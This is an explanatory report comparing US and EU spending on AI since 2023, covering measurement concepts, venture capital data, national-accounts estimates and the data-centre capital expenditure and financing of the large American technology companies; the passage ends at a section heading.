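# Why US and EU spending on AI diverged after 2023: capital markets, venture capital and European growth

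## What AI investment is and how it is paid for

AI investment is money that companies, investors and governments commit to building or using artificial intelligence. It pays for specialised chips, data centres, model training and stakes in young AI companies. Since 2023 the United States has spent far more on AI than the European Union, and the gap widened through 2026. In *AI and the euro area economy*, the European Central Bank's Philip Lane (2026) put digital investment at about 27% of all US investment in 2025, against 13% in the euro area. These figures cover software, computing equipment and data centres, and the European figure also includes research by technology firms.

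In this report, "the EU" means the 27 member states, "the euro area" means the members that use the euro, and "Europe" means the whole continent, including the United Kingdom.

### Funding rounds, capital expenditure and national accounts

Newspapers use the word "investment" for at least three different things.

In a funding round, a company issues new shares and investors pay cash for them. The reported size of the round is the cash raised, whether the company spends it on salaries, computing or advertising, or leaves it in the bank. Most rounds for young AI companies involve venture capital (VC), which is money invested in young private companies that may grow fast but often fail.

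Capital expenditure is what a company spends on lasting assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. The most quoted figures are those of the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud data centres: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the owner of Google) and Meta. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) of the US Federal Reserve, measures their capital expenditure as the purchases of property and equipment that they report to the American securities regulator. That total includes assets unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and excludes some of the data centre space that the hyperscalers lease from others. It also covers spending worldwide. Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its 2025 financial year, "more than half" of it in the United States, according to a company statement cited in *Artificial Intelligence and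 the US Economy*, by Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) of the Bank of Italy.

National accounts, the statistics behind gross domestic product (GDP), record investment in the country where it takes place, so a data centre that Microsoft builds in Ireland counts as Irish investment. Their term for investment is gross fixed capital formation, which Eurostat's *Gross fixed capital formation (GFCF)* (2023) defines as resident producers' investments in fixed assets, minus disposals. Fixed assets are produced assets that a producer uses for more than a year. Shares are not fixed assets, so a funding round adds nothing to this measure until the company spends the money on fixed assets.

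Fixed assets can be intangible, as software is. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) is a paper by economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles American GDP. In one of its examples, a telephone company pays $100 for customer service software that includes AI, and the accounts record $100 of investment. If the company writes the software itself, spending $50 on research and $50 on programming, the accounts still record $100 of investment, although nobody sold anything. But when a software firm pays $25 to use an AI code generator for three months, the accounts record no investment. They treat the fee as an intermediate input, something used up in production like electricity.

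The American accounts have no separate line for AI. Highfill and colleagues point out that the underlying tables distinguish three types of powered circular saw blade for woodworking but have no product category for AI alone. The bureau's director, Arora (2026), promised to publish in 2026 a first set of experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy. Strassner explains in *AI, data and the update of the System of National Accounts* that the 2025 revision of the international accounting rules adds AI as a subcategory of software. For now, researchers have to estimate the AI share of broader categories.

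In *Measuring AI investment*, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimates that AI investment in the EU was €257 billion in 2023. It multiplies each of several broad spending totals by a coefficient, such as the AI share of a country's patents. It also counts items that funding databases and companies' capital expenditure leave out, such as the pay of computing specialists, staff training and the value of a firm's internal organisation. The total therefore cannot sensibly be compared with a hyperscaler's capital expenditure.

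Headline figures for AI spending also mix money spent with money promised. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had to publish both because of its stock market listing. Its compute and infrastructure expense in the first half of 2026 was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Its commitments to buy computing, which it largely cannot cancel, were nearly 58 times as large, at $518 billion, according to Dina's *We must pay Google the difference* (2026).

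### One dollar from a pension fund to a chip order

When an American pension fund puts one dollar into a venture fund, it exchanges cash for a claim on the venture fund's future gains. The pension fund is an institutional investor, meaning that it invests other people's money. Its managers would call this an investment, although no company has received anything yet and no new asset exists.

The venture fund then uses the dollar to buy newly issued shares in an AI company, and funding-round databases count it at this point. If the fund had bought existing shares from an early employee instead, the dollar would have gone to the employee and the company would have had nothing extra to spend. The fund hopes to turn its shares back into cash through an exit, meaning a sale of the company or a stock market listing.

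Next the AI company pays a cloud provider. Many AI developers own few data centres and rent computing by the hour, so they record the payment as a running cost rather than capital expenditure. In the national accounts, whether the payment counts as investment depends on what the computing was used for. Carpinelli and colleagues give the example of OpenAI training a new model on Amazon's cloud. If OpenAI records the bill as research and development, it counts as investment in intellectual property. Computing rented to answer a business customer's questions does not count, because it creates no lasting asset.

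Finally, the cloud provider orders chips. The purchase counts as capital expenditure in its accounts and as equipment investment in the country where it installs them. In practice this step comes first, because the provider needs servers before it can rent them out. It pays from its own profits or borrowing and recovers the money from later cloud bills. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that putting a modern rack with 72 AI chips into service costs about $4.5 million, including buildings and cooling, and that the rack itself accounts for roughly two-thirds of this.

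| What happens to the dollar | Counted in funding rounds? | Counted in capital expenditure? | Counted as investment in national accounts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pension fund pays into a venture fund | No | No | No |
| Venture fund buys new shares in an AI company | Yes | No | No |
| AI company rents computing to train a model | No | No | Yes, as research and development |
| AI company rents computing to serve business customers | No | No | No |
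| Cloud provider buys chips and servers | No | Yes | Yes, as equipment |

Adding funding rounds to capital expenditure would count the same dollar twice. The national accounts can also record it twice, but with better reason, because the spending results in two assets, a trained model and a server.

A cloud company's investment in an AI developer may also return to it as revenue. Microsoft invested over $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, while OpenAI's models became part of Microsoft's cloud business. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, which ran its models largely on Amazon's cloud when Carpinelli and colleagues wrote in January 2026.

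Investment in a country also differs from output in that country. If an American cloud provider imports a server from Mexico for $100, US investment rises by $100, but the accounts subtract $100 of imports, so US GDP does not change. Carpinelli and colleagues found that technology investment contributed more than one percentage point to annualised US growth in the first quarter of 2025 before they subtracted technology imports, and about 0.3 points afterwards.

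### Where the money comes from

A company can pay for AI out of retained profits, by selling shares, by borrowing through bonds or loans, or with public funds.

Retained profits are the simplest source because the company needs no outsider's consent. The large American technology firms historically covered all their investment this way, but Lane observes that AI spending has now outgrown their cash flows. They have turned to bonds, which are tradable debts, and to private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks. The Bank of England expects the hyperscalers' AI-related bond issues to more than double in 2026 and exceed $305 billion, about 8% of all issuance by companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The public sector contributes a smaller share, and provided €69 billion of the OECD's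 €257 billion for the EU in 2023.

A young AI company has no profits to retain, and it usually cannot borrow from a bank. Lane explains that such firms have high initial costs, a long and uncertain path to profit, and mostly intangible assets. A bank can take a haulage firm's lorries as collateral and sell them if the firm fails, but half-finished code is worth little to anyone else, and skilled staff can leave.

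Lending to start-ups is also unattractive because the lender earns only interest on the ones that succeed. If a bank lends €1 million for a year to each of ten software start-ups at 8% interest, and six fail and leave nothing to sell, the other four repay €4.32 million in total and the bank loses more than half its money. An investor who bought shares for the same sums would also lose the six stakes, but if one of the survivors grew twentyfold in value, that stake alone would be worth €20 million. The bank would earn €80,000 in interest from the same company. Charging much higher interest does not solve the problem, since a company without revenue cannot pay it.

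Lending patterns fit this account. According to Lane's figures, firms in healthcare and in information technology and media received more than half of private credit in the euro area over the three years to 2025, but only around 5% of bank lending. Established companies that only want to use AI can fund it more easily, and so far they have paid for it mainly from their own funds.

### Countries that build AI and countries that use it

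Lane separates the firms that create AI from the much larger number that adopt it, and roughly the same distinction applies to countries. Building AI means designing chips, running large data centres and training the most capable models. The companies that do this at the largest scale are mostly headquartered in the United States and China. Carpinelli and colleagues name France's Mistral as the notable exception among model developers, and they put the American share of the world's data centre capacity at roughly half. Using AI means buying access to these systems and reorganising work around them. Every country that builds AI also uses it, and some regions that mainly use AI hold important parts of the supply chain. The Netherlands, for example, has ASML, which makes machines for chip factories.

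Under the accounting rules, when a German manufacturer pays for a short subscription to an American model running in an American data centre, Germany records an imported service and no investment, while the server running the model is already counted in US investment. A country can therefore record little AI investment and still use a good deal of AI. Lane similarly argues that countries need not all invest to the same extent, and notes that euro area payments to owners of US-located intellectual property grew fivefold in a decade. Those payments cover much more than AI, but they show that a region can obtain foreign technology without building it, and that it has to keep paying for it.

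### Labour productivity and total factor productivity

Economists care about AI investment largely because it might affect productivity. Labour productivity is output per hour worked or per worker. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that additional labour and capital do not explain.

Take an office of ten people who work 400 hours a week between them and produce €20,000 of services. Their labour productivity is €50 an hour. The firm then expands its stock of computers and software by 15%. Hours stay the same, output rises to €22,000, and labour productivity is now €55 an hour, an increase of 10%. To find TFP, economists subtract the contribution of each input, weighted by its share of income. If capital earns a third of the income and labour two-thirds, the sum is:

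TFP growth = 10% − (1/3 × 15%) − (2/3 × 0%) = 5%

Half of the improvement came from having more equipment, and half from using all inputs more efficiently. If output had risen only to €21,000, labour productivity would still have grown by 5%, with no growth in TFP. A country can raise its output per hour for a while by installing a lot of hardware. In practice the split is uncertain, and Soto and colleagues caution that statisticians may credit AI's gains to the wrong component.

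### Why the comparison starts in 2023, and what came before

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and spending on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or computer code, rose from 2023. Researchers use the release date as a practical dividing line. One method that Soto and colleagues describe extends the pre-2023 trend in computer investment and attributes any excess to AI. If the trend pointed to $150 billion in some year and firms spent $250 billion, the method would attribute the extra $100 billion to AI. The estimate becomes less reliable each year, because other things also push spending away from the old trend. AI investment was already growing before 2023, and the OECD's series for the EU shows a marked acceleration after 2019.

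Europe lagged the US in productivity long before their AI spending diverged. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, examined the lag for the European Commission in *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), usually known as the Draghi report. GDP per head in the EU was 34% below the US level after adjustment for price differences, compared with 31% in 2002. Draghi attributed around 70% of the gap to lower productivity. The rest must reflect less work done per inhabitant.

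European labour productivity rose from 22% of the American level in 1945 to 95% in 1995, but has since fallen below 80%. Hung Tran's *To bridge the transatlantic productivity divide, Europe needs structural reforms—and AI*, published by the Atlantic Council, reports that EU labour productivity grew by 1.5% a year between 1999 and 2008, by 1.0% between 2010 and 2019, and by 0.4% since then, a period that includes the pandemic and the 2022 energy shock. American labour productivity growth averaged 1.5% for most of the years after 2000.

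The Draghi report attributes the productivity gap mainly to Europe having largely missed the first digital revolution, both in creating technology companies and in spreading their products through the rest of the economy. Excluding the main information and communication industries, productivity grew by 0.8% a year in the United States and 0.6% in ten EU countries between 2000 and 2019, which the report treats as broadly level. This comparison shows more about where the gap is than why it exists, since removing America's fastest-growing industries was bound to make Europe look better. It may also understate the role of technology, because American finance and professional services pulled ahead too, partly by using digital tools well.

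Draghi attributes this to Europe's industrial structure, which hardly changed. The biggest American spenders on research were car and drug companies in the 2000s, software and hardware companies in the 2010s, and digital companies in the 2020s. In Europe, car makers dominated throughout, and investment stayed in mature technologies where the scope for further gains was shrinking. So when generative AI arrived, the United States already had a group of very profitable digital companies with data centres to expand, while the EU had few such firms.

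## How large the gap is, measure by measure

American AI companies raised about twelve times as much venture capital in 2025 as AI companies in the EU. In the same year, digital investment made up about twice as large a share of all investment in the United States as in the euro area. These figures are compatible because the venture capital figure covers only money that investors gave to young AI companies, while the digital investment figure covers software and computers that businesses of every kind bought. Digital investment is also measured here as a share of all investment, which already allows for the different sizes of the two economies.

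### Venture capital received by AI companies

The larger ratio comes from the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. American AI firms received $194 billion in venture capital in 2025, about 75% of the world total, while EU firms received $15.8 billion, about 6%. British firms received another $13.8 billion, almost as much as those in the whole EU. The American total was 12.3 times that of the EU but 6.6 times that of the EU and the UK combined, so it matters whether a comparison with Europe includes the UK.

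The OECD takes its deal data from Preqin, a British data company, and identifies AI firms by their industry category and by keywords in their descriptions. The series excludes loans, public spending and investment that established companies fund from their own profits, so the hyperscalers' data centres are not included. Figures for the latest year tend to be too low at first because Preqin adds many deals later, especially small ones.

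Worldwide, venture capital for AI firms fell from $257.3 billion in 2021 to $123.6 billion in 2023, then more than doubled to $258.7 billion in 2025. Most of the increase went to American firms. They received venture capital worth slightly less than 0.4% of US GDP in 2024 and about 0.64% in 2025, based on a 2025 GDP of about $30.5 trillion.

### How much of the ratio comes from a few very large deals

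The median AI deal in 2025 was worth $5 million, but the mean was $35.8 million because a few deals were very large. Deals of more than $100 million accounted for about 73% of the money. The five largest came to nearly $63 billion, about a quarter of the world total.

Suppose that all five went to American companies. Without them, the ratio would be:

(194 − 63) / 15.8 = 131 / 15.8 ≈ 8.3

Five transactions would then explain why the ratio is twelve rather than eight. But this calculation removes the largest transactions only from the US total. The French model developer Mistral raised €1.7 billion (about $2 billion) in 2025, more than a tenth of everything EU firms received. Excluding that round too lowers the EU total to about $13.8 billion and raises the ratio to 9.5.

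A stricter test removes every deal of more than $1 billion. These deals totaled roughly $125 billion in 2025, almost half of all AI venture capital. If all of them except Mistral's were American, the remaining American total would be about five times the remaining EU total. The true ratio must be higher, since some of the largest rounds went to companies elsewhere. A few very large deals therefore account for a good part of the ratio, but American AI companies would still have raised far more than EU ones without them.

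Whether to exclude the giant deals depends on the question. A founder in Lyon who needs €5 million learns little from a Californian company raising $40 billion. But the giant deals are the most relevant data for anyone who wants to know where companies can build the most capable models, because training those models costs billions, more than investors who fund only ordinary rounds can provide.

### Private investment as Stanford counts it

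The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives a slightly wider gap. Private investment in American AI companies reached $285.9 billion in 2025, 13.7 times the $20.9 billion invested in Europe. The data, from the company Quid, include private equity as well as venture capital and cover AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013.

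Among European countries, the UK raised the most, at $5.9 billion, followed by France with $4.4 billion, Germany with $3.9 billion, Belgium with $1.2 billion and Sweden with just under $1 billion. Without the UK, the European total was about $15 billion. Some of that went to countries outside the EU, such as Switzerland, so on these figures American companies raised at least 19 times as much as EU companies.

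Most of this gap is recent. American investment grew by 160.2% in 2025 and European investment by 7.2%. These growth rates imply that the United States attracted about $110 billion in 2024 and Europe about $19.5 billion, a ratio of 5.6, which more than doubled in 2025. The American total for 2025 was 38% of all private investment in American AI companies since 2013. OpenAI's $40 billion round was nearly twice the European total, although the 2025 ratio would still be 11.8 without it.

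The United States also had more newly funded AI companies. Investors funded 1,953 there for the first time in 2025, compared with 172 in the UK, 92 in Germany and 84 in France. That was 5.6 times as many as in the three European countries combined, and the United States raised 20 times as much money. The Dutch technology investor Prosus states in *State of AI in Europe* (2026) that Europe has about as many AI start-ups as the United States. That could be true of all existing start-ups, but it is not true of those first funded in 2025.

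Stanford also publishes a broader total, corporate investment, which was $581.7 billion worldwide in 2025. This total should be read with more caution because $214.4 billion of it was mergers and acquisitions. That money normally goes to the acquired company's previous owners, so the company itself may have no more to spend on AI than before.

### How far the databases disagree

Databases can differ widely on AI investment in the same country and year. The OECD reports that British AI firms received $13.8 billion in 2025, more than twice Stanford's figure of $5.9 billion. Three British deals in the OECD data total $6.7 billion, which is more than Stanford's figure for the entire country.

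The growth rates also conflict. Prosus put European venture capital for AI at $21.8 billion in 2025, close to Stanford's figure, but reported growth of 58% in a year, compared with Stanford's 7%. If Prosus is right, European funding grew strongly and lost ground only because US funding grew even faster, whereas Stanford's figures suggest that European funding hardly grew. Prosus invests in technology companies and its report argues for more European venture funding, but that gives it no obvious reason to exaggerate growth.

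The estimates differ most for generative AI. The OECD counted $35.3 billion of venture capital for generative AI firms worldwide in 2025, while Stanford counted $170.9 billion of private investment. OpenAI's $40 billion round is larger than the OECD's total, so the OECD must either classify OpenAI under another heading or record the round differently. By Stanford's count, American generative AI companies raised $163.6 billion, about 51 times the $3.2 billion raised by European ones. That ratio is weak evidence of the size of the gap, because the totals depend so much on which companies are classified as generative AI.

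All these sources show that the United States is far ahead. They are much less reliable for individual European countries and for year-to-year changes.

### Funding for all start-ups

Atomico, a London venture capital firm, tracks funding for technology start-ups of every kind, so it doesn't have to decide what counts as AI. *L'écart d'investissement dans les start-ups technologiques se creuse* (Saillofest, 2026) uses Atomico's latest figures to report that American start-ups raised 3.4 times as much as European ones in 2017 and 7.4 times as much in the first nine months of 2026.

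European funding also grew. Atomico expects European start-ups to raise $81 billion in 2026, which would be 62% more than in 2025 and the second-highest total on record. American start-ups raised $450 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than three times the $145 billion they raised in all of 2024. The ratio of 7.4 compares the same nine months in both regions, which implies that European start-ups had raised about $61 billion by the end of September. Dividing the American total by Atomico's full-year forecast for Europe gives a lower ratio, 5.6, because it compares nine months with twelve.

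"Europe" again includes the UK, which accounts for a large share of the total. In the first half of 2026, British technology companies raised €18.7 billion, German ones €6.3 billion and French ones €6.0 billion, according to Tech.eu's *More capital, fewer deals* (2026). The UK raised as much as the next five countries combined. If the UK accounted for 40% of Atomico's European total, the US would lead the rest of Europe by about 12 to 1, compared with 7.4 to 1 when the UK is included.

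Much of the funding in this series went to companies that have nothing to do with AI, such as payment companies and arms manufacturers. The AI share again depends on classification. Tech.eu assigned €5.9 billion to AI in the first half of 2026, less than a sixth of what the six leading countries raised. Prosus attributes more than 30% of European venture capital to AI. A company that uses AI to design drugs could reasonably be classified under AI or health, and putting it under health makes the AI total smaller.

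### Digital investment in the national accounts

Digital investment made up 27.3% of all investment in the United States and 13.0% in the euro area in 2025, according to the figures Lane gave, which come from a proxy that European Central Bank staff built from national accounts. The American share rose by three percentage points from 24.3% in 2024, and the euro area's by 0.6 points from 12.4%. Between 2014 and 2025, digital investment grew by just over 60% in the euro area and more than doubled in the United States, where growth accelerated markedly in 2025 as companies built more data centres.

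Measures of digital investment have an advantage over funding rounds because they record what businesses bought or produced for themselves, whoever paid. They include a German insurer's new servers as well as an American hyperscaler's. But they cannot separate AI from other technology, so replacing old office laptops raises digital investment as much as spending the same sum on AI chips.

Only the European side of the comparison includes research by technology firms, which raises the European share, so the real gap is probably somewhat wider than the published one. The latest European growth is also partly a projection, because annual accounts for the euro area ran only to 2024 and the bank's staff extended the series using the growth in output of digital services.

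Economists at the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, reached a similar result using a different source. *Europe's position in the global AI landscape* (Revoltella, Weiss and Wolski, 2026) puts software investment in 2024 at more than €350 billion in the United States and €110 billion in the EU. US investment was 3.2 times the EU's in euros, but only about twice as large relative to GDP.

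### The OECD and Commission estimate

The experimental estimate of €257 billion for the EU in 2023 is an attempt to measure investment in AI itself across the whole economy. *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues, 2025) sets out the full method, which builds on a 2020 study by Nepelski and Sobolewski. The estimate depends heavily on "AI intensity coefficients", the multipliers used to calculate AI's share of each spending total.

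For research and development, the coefficient is the average of AI's shares of a country's patents and scientific publications. In Germany these shares were 2.5% and 15.1%, which gives a coefficient of 8.8%. Germany's AI research spending of €10.8 billion therefore corresponds to total research spending of about €123 billion. For computers, software and telecommunications equipment, the coefficient is the ratio of AI patents to patents in information and communication technology.

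This method assumes that patents reflect the products on sale, so that if 20% of digital patents concern AI, about 20% of digital products do. It also assumes that businesses buy products in the same proportions as suppliers offer them. Neither assumption holds well for a small country that imports its technology. Slovakia, Slovenia and Romania had no AI patents in the data, so the method assigns them no AI investment in computers or software. Lithuania has a coefficient of 133%, because the researchers define AI patents separately from digital ones and Lithuania had more of the former. This would mean that Lithuanian businesses spent more on AI computers than on all computers, which is impossible. The coefficients for Greece (83%) and Sweden (10%) are weak evidence of how companies there use their computers.

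Errors in the estimates for small countries have little effect on the EU total. Fonteneau and colleagues tested how much the total changes under different methods. Adding other indicators, such as the share of computing specialists who work on AI, lowered it by 6% to about €242 billion. Raising and lowering the coefficients according to how much they vary between countries gave a range of €220 billion to €294 billion. The OECD's paper on venture capital quotes the top of that range. The range does not account for the possibility that patents are a poor guide to spending, or for differences in definition, which can be huge. For example, an earlier study by the Commission's researchers put EU investment in AI at between €12.7 billion and €16 billion in 2020.

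About 41% of the EU's €257 billion, or €105 billion, is spending on skills, nearly all of it the pay of computing specialists. Another 9% covers branding, design and the organisation of firms. The researchers had no matching figures for other countries, so they compared the EU with the United States only on research, software and equipment. On that basis, the United States invested €313.9 billion in 2023 and the EU €128.8 billion, a ratio of 2.4. The ratio was highest in research, at 2.7, and lowest in computer hardware, at 2.1. Comparing the full €257 billion with an American figure that excludes skills would make the EU look almost level.

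The estimate stops in 2023 and its patent data stop in 2021, so it cannot show how the gap has changed during the AI boom. Earlier changes are also hard to interpret. The EU series for equipment and software dipped in 2023 largely because AI's share of patents fell, not because companies bought less. The OECD was considering an update for 2024 and 2025. But if the update still relies on old patent data, it will miss any sudden shift from ordinary servers to AI servers, because the share that the method assigns to AI will stay the same.

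### The figures side by side

The table below also compares each amount with GDP. The 2025 rows use rounded GDP figures of $30.5 trillion for the United States, $21 trillion for the EU, and $26.5 trillion for the EU, the UK, Switzerland and Norway together. The 2023 and 2024 rows use GDP for those years. The digital investment row assumes that total investment was about a fifth of GDP on both sides and that euro area GDP was about €15.5 trillion, so its GDP shares and money ratio are rough.

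| Measure and period | United States | European side | Ratio in money | Share of GDP: US / European side | Ratio relative to GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI companies, 2025 (Stanford HAI) | $285.9bn | Europe: $20.9bn | 13.7 | 0.94% / 0.08% | 11.9 |
| Venture capital for AI companies, 2025 (OECD) | $194bn | EU: $15.8bn | 12.3 | 0.64% / 0.08% | 8.5 |
| Funding for all start-ups, January to September 2026 (Atomico) | $450bn | Europe: about $61bn | 7.4 | 1.5% / 0.2% of 2025 GDP | 6.4 |
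| Digital investment, 2025 (Lane) | 27.3% of investment | Euro area: 13.0% of investment | about 3.7 | about 5.5% / 2.6% | 2.1 |
| Software investment, 2024 (Revoltella and colleagues) | over €350bn | EU: €110bn | 3.2 | 1.2% / 0.6% | 2.0 |
| AI research, software and equipment, 2023 (Fonteneau and colleagues) | €313.9bn | EU: €128.8bn | 2.4 | 1.2% / 0.75% | 1.6 |
| The same, plus skills, branding, design and organisation, 2023 (Fonteneau and colleagues) | no estimate | EU: €257bn | – | – / 1.5% | – |

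Adjusting for GDP narrows every gap, but the US remains ahead on every measure. The American economy is about 1.45 times as large as the EU's, which explains only a small part of a twelvefold difference. The ratio of 2.1 from Lane's figures compares shares of GDP, so it should be compared with the OECD's GDP-adjusted ratio of 8.5 rather than the unadjusted 12.3.

The remaining spread arises mainly because broad measures include a lot of ordinary spending, on which the two economies differ much less. For example, two regions of equal size might each spend €100 billion a year on payroll software, laptops and network cables. If the first spends another €120 billion on AI and the second another €10 billion, the first invests twelve times as much in AI but only twice as much in digital technology overall (€220 billion against €110 billion). A ratio of two in the national accounts is therefore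 compatible with a ratio of twelve in AI, although it does not prove one.

The ratios also differ because they cover different years. The lowest ratio in the table is for 2023, before the largest American funding rounds. Stanford's ratio was about 5.6 as recently as 2024, so part of the difference between the top and bottom rows comes from the gap growing over two years.

Finally, the rows measure different parts of the AI economy. The first two show how much money young AI companies can raise, where the EU is very far behind. The national accounts come closer to showing how much technology is available to businesses, and that gap is much smaller, though still wide. Fonteneau and colleagues come nearest to measuring AI investment as a whole, but their estimate depends most on assumptions.

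### Cases that the measures treat differently

If an American company built a data centre near Dublin for €1 billion, with €600 million going to servers and €400 million to buildings, none of that spending would appear in the three funding series. The company's accounts would show €1 billion of capital expenditure, which newspapers would usually add to the American total. The European Central Bank's proxy would count the full €1 billion as digital investment in the euro area. The method of Fonteneau and colleagues would exclude the buildings and multiply the server spending by Ireland's coefficient of 31.9%, so €191 million would count as AI investment in the EU, even if the servers ran only AI models.

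Each of these answers is valid, because the data centre increases computing capacity in Europe, while an American company owns it, decides how to use it and collects the profits. But national accounts can make Europe look stronger than European companies are. Ireland's research figures are another example. Fonteneau and colleagues estimate that Irish investment in AI research was €4.3 billion in 2023, more than France's €3.9 billion, although France has about twelve times as many inhabitants. Foreign multinationals hold a great deal of intellectual property in Irish subsidiaries, and the accounts record the subsidiaries' purchases of it as Irish investment.

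The opposite difficulty arises when, for example, a French start-up raises €100 million, with €80 million coming from American funds and €20 million from a French one. The OECD's headline series counts investment by the recipient's location, so all €100 million goes to the EU's total. The OECD also publishes figures by investor, which divide each deal equally among the countries involved, so France and the United States would each get €50 million. If the start-up uses the money to train a model that it owns, the investment appears in the French national accounts, even when it rents the computing from a data centre in Virginia.

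American investors supplied 42% of the venture capital that AI and data companies in the EU received between 2014 and 2024, Revoltella and colleagues found. The gap between the US and the EU is narrower when investment is counted by the investor's country rather than the recipient's, partly because American companies also attract a great deal of foreign money. In 2025, American investors put $124 billion into AI companies worldwide, 8.6 times the $14.5 billion that EU investors put in. That ratio is rather uncertain because about $36 billion of that year's deals had no identified investor country.

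The investor data are also inconsistent. Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, downloaded them from the OECD's website and found that the EU total for 2025 was $39.5 billion, while the figures for individual member states added up to $13.8 billion. They could not reconcile the two. The lower number is close to the $14.5 billion in the OECD's published paper and looks more plausible, but the EU total on the website would make European investors appear nearly three times as active.

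Adding funding rounds to capital expenditure counts some money twice. If an American AI company raises $10 billion and pays $6 billion of it to a cloud provider, which spends it on servers, the sum comes to $16 billion, although investors put in only $10 billion.

In the OECD data, 42% of all AI venture capital in 2025, or $109.3 billion, went to IT infrastructure and hosting. This category includes developers such as Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, which need a lot of computing power. The OECD does not report how these companies spent the money, but a good part of it must have gone to cloud providers and then into chips.

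Double counting also distorts the comparison between the US and the EU. If the company in the example were French and rented its computing from an American provider, the $10 billion would count as European funding, and $6 billion of it would count again as American capital expenditure. The US total would then include $6 billion that investors had given to a French company.

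## Data-centre spending by the large American technology companies

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent just over $210 billion on capital expenditure between July and September 2026, as Fitzgerald calculated in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). That is more than all American AI companies raised in venture capital in 2025, and 13 times what AI companies in the EU raised that year.

Figures like these support an argument that most of the gap comes from the budgets of four companies that can build data centres without venture capital. On this view, ending Europe's shortage of venture capital would leave most of the gap in place. The argument holds only if the four companies' spending on AI is large compared with the venture capital that Europe lacks, and if they are spending mainly their own money.

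### How much the four companies spend

In the third quarter of 2026 alone, the four companies spent 84% of what they spent in all of 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $250 billion. In October 2026, their forecasts to investors for 2026 spending added up to between $720 billion and $740 billion, nearly three times the 2024 total.

The table shows where the increase came from. The 2025 figures are calculated from Fitzgerald's growth rates, and Microsoft's figure for the third quarter of 2026 comes from Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026).

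| Company | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 | Guidance for 2026, given in January | Guidance for 2026, given in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $36bn | $78.7bn | $200bn | $220bn |
| Microsoft | about $35bn | $45.2bn | over $140bn (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170bn |
| Alphabet | about $24bn | $51.4bn | $175–185bn | $195–205bn |
| Meta | about $19bn | $34.9bn | $115–135bn | $135–145bn |
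| Total | about $114bn | $210bn | over $640bn | $720–740bn |

Between January and October the combined guidance rose by roughly $80 billion, about five times the venture capital that EU AI companies received in 2025.

The companies could still fall short of their spending forecasts. They had spent about $515 billion by the end of September and would have to spend another $205 billion to $225 billion in the last quarter to meet them. Meta would have to spend at least $49 billion, 40% more than in the third quarter. Microsoft has already cut its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

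The companies have not given spending figures for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its capital expenditure to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks combined spending of a trillion dollars is likely unless the industry deliberately slows down. That would require growth of about 37%, less than half the rate of the past year.

### What the totals include

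These totals overstate American investment in AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion (65%) of the company's $78.7 billion in the third quarter, and the rest went to other parts of Amazon, including its warehouses. Part of the cloud division's share also pays for ordinary computing, such as storing a retailer's customer records. Alphabet's total is closer to pure AI spending, since the company says the vast majority of its capital expenditure goes to technical infrastructure that supports its AI work.

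The totals also cover spending worldwide, though Europe's share is probably modest, because Lane finds that investment in data centre construction has remained relatively low in the euro area.

Differences in definition also affect the figures slightly. Fitzgerald counts finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases, while Amazon's guidance covers only cash spending.

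### How the companies pay for it

Alphabet spreads the cost of a server over six years in its accounts. If it buys $60 billion of servers, it pays the suppliers in full near the start, but its reported profit falls by only about $10 billion a year. During a building boom, profits therefore fall much less than cash balances. Investors instead watch free cash flow, the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital expenditure.

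The four companies' combined free cash flow fell from $209.1 billion in the year to September 2025 to $150.6 billion in the year to June 2026 and $62.4 billion in the year to September 2026. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over the past year, according to Chittum. The other three together therefore still had about $105 billion left after paying for their data centres.

Together, the four companies covered their capital expenditure from their own operations over the past twelve months, but no longer comfortably by the end of the period. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion, although a European Commission fine and a large bill for chips that it sells to others lowered its cash flow that quarter.

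A company with negative free cash flow has to draw on its savings or raise outside money. The Bank of England expects the hyperscalers to issue over $305 billion of bonds for AI in 2026, equal to about two-fifths of their spending guidance for the year. The share of data-centre spending financed by debt may differ, since companies often borrow before they need the money and also have dividends and old debts to pay.

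Leasing data centres delays the cost further. Meta owns 20% of two data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are together expected to cost $41 billion. It has committed to paying its share, about $8 billion, and will rent the finished buildings from 2028 and 2029. The outside owners are providing the other $33 billion, which need not appear in Meta's capital expenditure. Fitzgerald was unsure whether Meta's own share would appear there either. Such projects often rely on private credit.

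Alphabet also had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four times its guidance for 2026. These commitments run over several years and cover inventory and energy as well as computing equipment. Alphabet had another $152 billion of obligations, including leases that had not yet begun.

The companies paid for the boom with their own money in 2024 and mostly did so in 2025, but their plans for 2027 depend more on lenders and shareholders, who may lose patience. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after its October results, reducing its market value by $500 billion. The fall can't be attributed to data-centre spending alone, because revenue and earnings had also disappointed and investors were worried about the search business. Microsoft's shares rose about 4% after its results, despite similarly heavy spending.

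### Why Europe has no counterpart

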